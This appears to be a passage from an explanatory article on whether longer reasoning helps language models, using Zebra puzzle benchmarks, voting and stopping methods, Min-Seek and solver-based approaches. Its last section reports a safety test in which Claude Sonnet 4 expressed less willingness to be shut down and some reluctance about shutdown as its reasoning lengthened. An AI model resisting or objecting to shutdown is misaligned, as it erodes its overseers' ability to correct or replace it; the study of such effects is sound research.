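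The same problem could make accuracy rise in the controlled set-up. If the requested budget was also a hard limit, smaller budgets would have cut off more runs before they finished.

Unfinished runs are unlikely to explain the whole decline. The long Titans run ended with an answer, and the decline also appears on 5×5 puzzles, which need far fewer tokens. Counting the unanswered runs at each rank would show how much they contributed.

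## What the result means for test-time compute

The phrase "more thinking" can refer to three different questions:

- Does a larger token budget raise a model's average accuracy?
- Of two runs on the same puzzle, is the longer one more likely to be right?
- Do harder puzzles lead to longer reasoning traces?

The decline in the natural set-up shows only that, of two runs on the same puzzle, the longer one was less likely to be right. The controlled set-up tested larger budgets, which helped four models and had no clear effect on the other five. Because the study ranked runs within each puzzle, the decline doesn't show whether harder puzzles lead to longer traces.

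Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. Between the easiest and hardest levels, its average output grew from about 4,200 to 19,900 tokens and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%. This doesn't show that GPT-5 would have solved more of the hard puzzles by writing less.

The word "budget" is ambiguous because one run of 16,000 tokens uses about as many tokens as eight runs of 2,000 but can fail in different ways. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that treating such methods as interchangeable makes results hard to compare across studies. The Zebra result concerns single traces, so it is not evidence against using more computation on several runs.

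### What more tokens and more samples bought on ZebraLogic

The *ZebraLogic* benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, from 2×2 to 6×6, and a model must fill in the whole grid correctly. A puzzle with N people and M categories has (N!)^M possible arrangements before the clues rule any out. That is 216 for a 3×3 puzzle and about 25 billion for a 5×5. Accuracy fell steeply as this number grew:

| Possible arrangements | o1 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
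|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 84.7% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 92.1% | 95.7% | 28.9% | 19.6% |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 78.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Over 10 billion | 42.5% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| All puzzles | 81.0% | 78.7% | 36.2% | 31.7% |

These scores are now out of date, and o1's are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs. But the scores still show how much reasoning models had gained over Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models and solved almost none of the largest puzzles.

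An early version of o1, o1-preview, generated about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle and solved 71.4%. GPT-4o generated about 540 tokens per puzzle. Running GPT-4o 32 times per puzzle and taking a majority vote raised its accuracy from 31.7% to 38.0%. Those 32 runs would have used about 17,000 tokens, more than three times as many as o1-preview used. Increasing the number of runs to 128 brought no further gain.

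At least one of the 128 runs was right on 69.1% of the puzzles, so the main difficulty was picking out the right answer. On the largest puzzles, though, that figure was only 7%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, since o1-preview was also trained differently, but it gives no reason to prefer short traces on Zebra puzzles in general.

The benefit of longer reasoning also had a limit. The researchers measured difficulty by how many times a standard solver program ran into a contradiction and had to backtrack. On puzzles with fewer than 20 of these conflicts, o1-preview wrote about 400 tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, its token count leveled off, so it used fewer tokens per conflict on the hardest puzzles. Too little reasoning may have caused some of its failures on those puzzles.

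The model also usually wrote more tokens when it was wrong than when it was right. This resembles the result in the natural set-up, but the comparison is across different puzzles, so differences in difficulty could explain it.

### Newer models

Models have since come close to solving the *ZebraLogic* benchmark. OpenAI's o3-mini led the official leaderboard in June 2026 with 91.7%, according to *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues, 2026). The website LLM Stats lists a score of 97.3% for an open-weight Qwen3 reasoning model. With so little room for improvement, a test of longer reasoning would now need bigger puzzles.

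No one appears to have published Zebra scores for the strongest models of 2026 at different effort settings, or repeated the ranked-length test on them. So it is unknown whether their longer runs are still less accurate.

Results from other tasks suggest that higher effort usually helps these models. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on company data, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 17.0 points higher at medium effort than at low. High effort added another 5.9 points, and extra-high added 4.0 more.

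On 45 shared problems in *The Endless Exam* (2026), a test of mathematical constructions, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 74.6 to 91.5 points between medium and high effort, but Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 75.6 to 36.9. Fable 5.1's share of valid answers also fell, from 87% to 44%. If invalid answers score zero, its valid answers averaged about 87 points at medium effort and 84 at high effort, so nearly all of the decline came from missing or unusable answers.

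Failed requests can also hide a gain from more reasoning. On the 300 puzzles in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many at its highest reasoning setting as with no reasoning, even though 35% of requests at that setting failed before returning a response. Any repeat of the Zebra test should therefore count unfinished runs separately from wrong answers.

### If continuing does harm, stop earlier

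If a model tends to abandon right answers as it keeps reasoning, stopping it earlier should help. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated how much in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They cut six models' reasoning traces on mathematics, science and programming questions at many points, and had the model answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end was 9.0 points below the peak.

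Those figures overstate what stopping earlier could achieve, because each peak was picked after the results were known. If a model had a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 32 points in a trace, with 16 answers per point, the best point would score about 75% by chance.

Guan and colleagues also found that most later steps left accuracy unchanged. On a set of mathematics problems, 78.8% of the tokens came after accuracy peaked, but accuracy then fell by only 1.8 points. Stopping earlier on these problems would save many tokens but barely improve accuracy. This fits the image-question experiments by Caldarella and colleagues, where a workable stopping rule slightly lowered accuracy.

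### If length marks a failed run, restart or vote

If long runs are usually ones that started badly, a fresh attempt is better than a shorter one. In the invented example of good and bad starts, a run that started badly had a 30% chance of being right, while a new run had a 66% chance. Wang and colleagues trained a model to restart in this way.

It is hard to recognize a failed run while it is still going, because a trace that is long for one puzzle may be short for another. A fixed length limit would keep restarting sound runs on the hardest puzzles.

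Running the model several times solves this problem because the runs can be compared. In the natural set-up, the shortest of five runs was more accurate than the longest, so picking the shortest would probably have beaten picking one at random. Gema and colleagues did not test whether picking the shortest would have beaten a majority vote.

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, compared these options on mathematics and science questions. They had found that right answers came from shorter runs, on average, than wrong answers to the same question. Their method, shortest majority vote, groups the runs by answer and gives each answer a score:

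score = number of runs ÷ log(average length of those runs)

The answer with the highest score wins. Because the logarithm grows slowly, the method is close to an ordinary majority vote with length as a tiebreaker. If six runs averaging 6,000 tokens give one answer and six averaging 12,000 give another, the shorter group's answer wins. But if the longer group has seven runs, its answer wins unless those runs average more than about 25,600 tokens.

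Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning*, give length more influence. They weight each vote by an estimate of how likely a run of that length is to be right. The method learns this from the test questions without an answer key, by treating the majority answer as correct. The table shows average accuracy for five models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, with 16 runs per question:

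| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Take the shortest run | 50.5% |
| Majority vote | 57.1% |
| Shortest majority vote | 57.6% |
| Length-weighted vote | 58.9% |

Most of the benefit comes from voting, and using length adds a little. Choosing the shortest of 16 runs is clearly worse than voting. A majority vote can't help with only two runs, but Zeng and colleagues report that taking the shorter one raised average accuracy on the mathematics problems from 48.2% to 50.3%.

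Length-weighted voting can work whether length causes errors or errors cause length, so its success doesn't favor either explanation. Parascandolo and colleagues also describe a third possible cause in GRPO, a common method for training reasoning models. GRPO divides the penalty for a wrong answer by the answer's length. A long wrong answer therefore receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which encourages the model to write more when it is failing.

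### Min-Seek

Another option is to make a model reason for longer but limit how much of its earlier reasoning it can see. *Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this called Min-Seek. Whenever the model tries to finish, the program adds the word "Wait" to make it think again. The model then sees only the question, its first attempt and the shortest of its later thoughts.

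For example, if the later thoughts have 400, 300, 400 and 250 tokens, the program keeps the first, replaces it with the second, discards the third, and replaces the second with the fourth. The rationale is that flawed thoughts tend to be long, so discarding the longer ones should make the model less likely to follow a flawed thought. This makes sense under both explanations, and it resembles the experiment in which Feng and colleagues removed failed attempts from a trace.

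The researchers tested Min-Seek on two small models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, using five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. They compared it with Budget Forcing, which also adds "Wait" but keeps all the earlier reasoning. Accuracy is relative to an ordinary run, so 1.10 means 10% higher (for example, 55% instead of 50%).

| Model | Budget Forcing, at its best | Min-Seek, with a limit of 100 or more extra thoughts |
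|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.069 | 1.137 |
| 7 billion parameters | 1.090 | just over 1.095 |

Budget Forcing did best with a limit of two extra thoughts and became unstable at much higher limits, while Min-Seek stayed accurate. For the larger model, Min-Seek's advantage over the best Budget Forcing result is tiny. Its main benefit is that nobody has to find the right reasoning length in advance.

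Metel and colleagues did not test Zebra puzzles, where discarding thoughts could be a problem. The model may retry an arrangement that a failed attempt had already ruled out, unless it repeats that conclusion in a thought it keeps. The method also requires control over the model's internal memory, so users of closed models such as Claude can't apply it themselves.

### Handing the clues to an exact solver

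A language model can leave the search in a Zebra puzzle to a conventional program. In NeuralExactCover, the system that Skaisgiris and colleagues built, the model translates each clue into a formal constraint, and the program finds the solution. If the program finds no solution or more than one, the model revises its translation.

The system solved 97.9% of the ZebraLogic puzzles with Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model. The researchers also created 400 larger puzzles, from 7×5 to 8×10. The system solved 84.75% of these with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which on its own reached its token limit every time without giving a solution.

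The comparison with reasoning models is less fair on the original puzzles, because the researchers limited models working alone to 4,096 tokens, fewer than o1-preview's average. A Qwen3 reasoning model with 30 billion parameters scored only 35.5%, while a version without extended reasoning scored 70.9%. Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning may have confused the model, but the limit is a simpler explanation. The reasoning model solved 92% of the smallest puzzles and none of those with over a million arrangements. The limit applied to every method according to the paper's main text, but only to models working alone according to its appendix.

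A solver eliminates search errors, but the model can still misread the clues. If it misread the clue about the cat in the three-person puzzle, exactly one solution would still remain, and the solver would accept it. The approach is also limited to problems that a model can translate into exact constraints, which excludes much of what people use reasoning models for.

### Testing at many reasoning lengths

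Gema and colleagues argue that developers should test models at many reasoning lengths, because a test at one length can miss problems that appear at another. Standard benchmarks may also miss these problems, since models stayed highly accurate on several common sets of arithmetic questions when they reasoned for longer.

The researchers extend this advice to safety tests. In one question from their Survival Instinct test, the model is told that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, then asked whether it is okay with that. In the controlled set-up, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning lengthened. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1.

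Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a large reasoning budget, it often expressed reluctance about being shut down, while questioning whether this preference was real or simulated. These are answers to multiple-choice questions, so they don't show that the model would resist a shutdown.

The researchers chose to focus on Survival Instinct, one of 15 safety tests, because its trends were clear, which makes it more likely that chance contributed to the result. Most of the other tests showed flat or noisy trends, and Gema and colleagues conclude that such effects depend on the model and the task. A developer therefore can't assume that a safety score measured with short reasoning will hold at the lengths people use, or that longer reasoning will make it worse.
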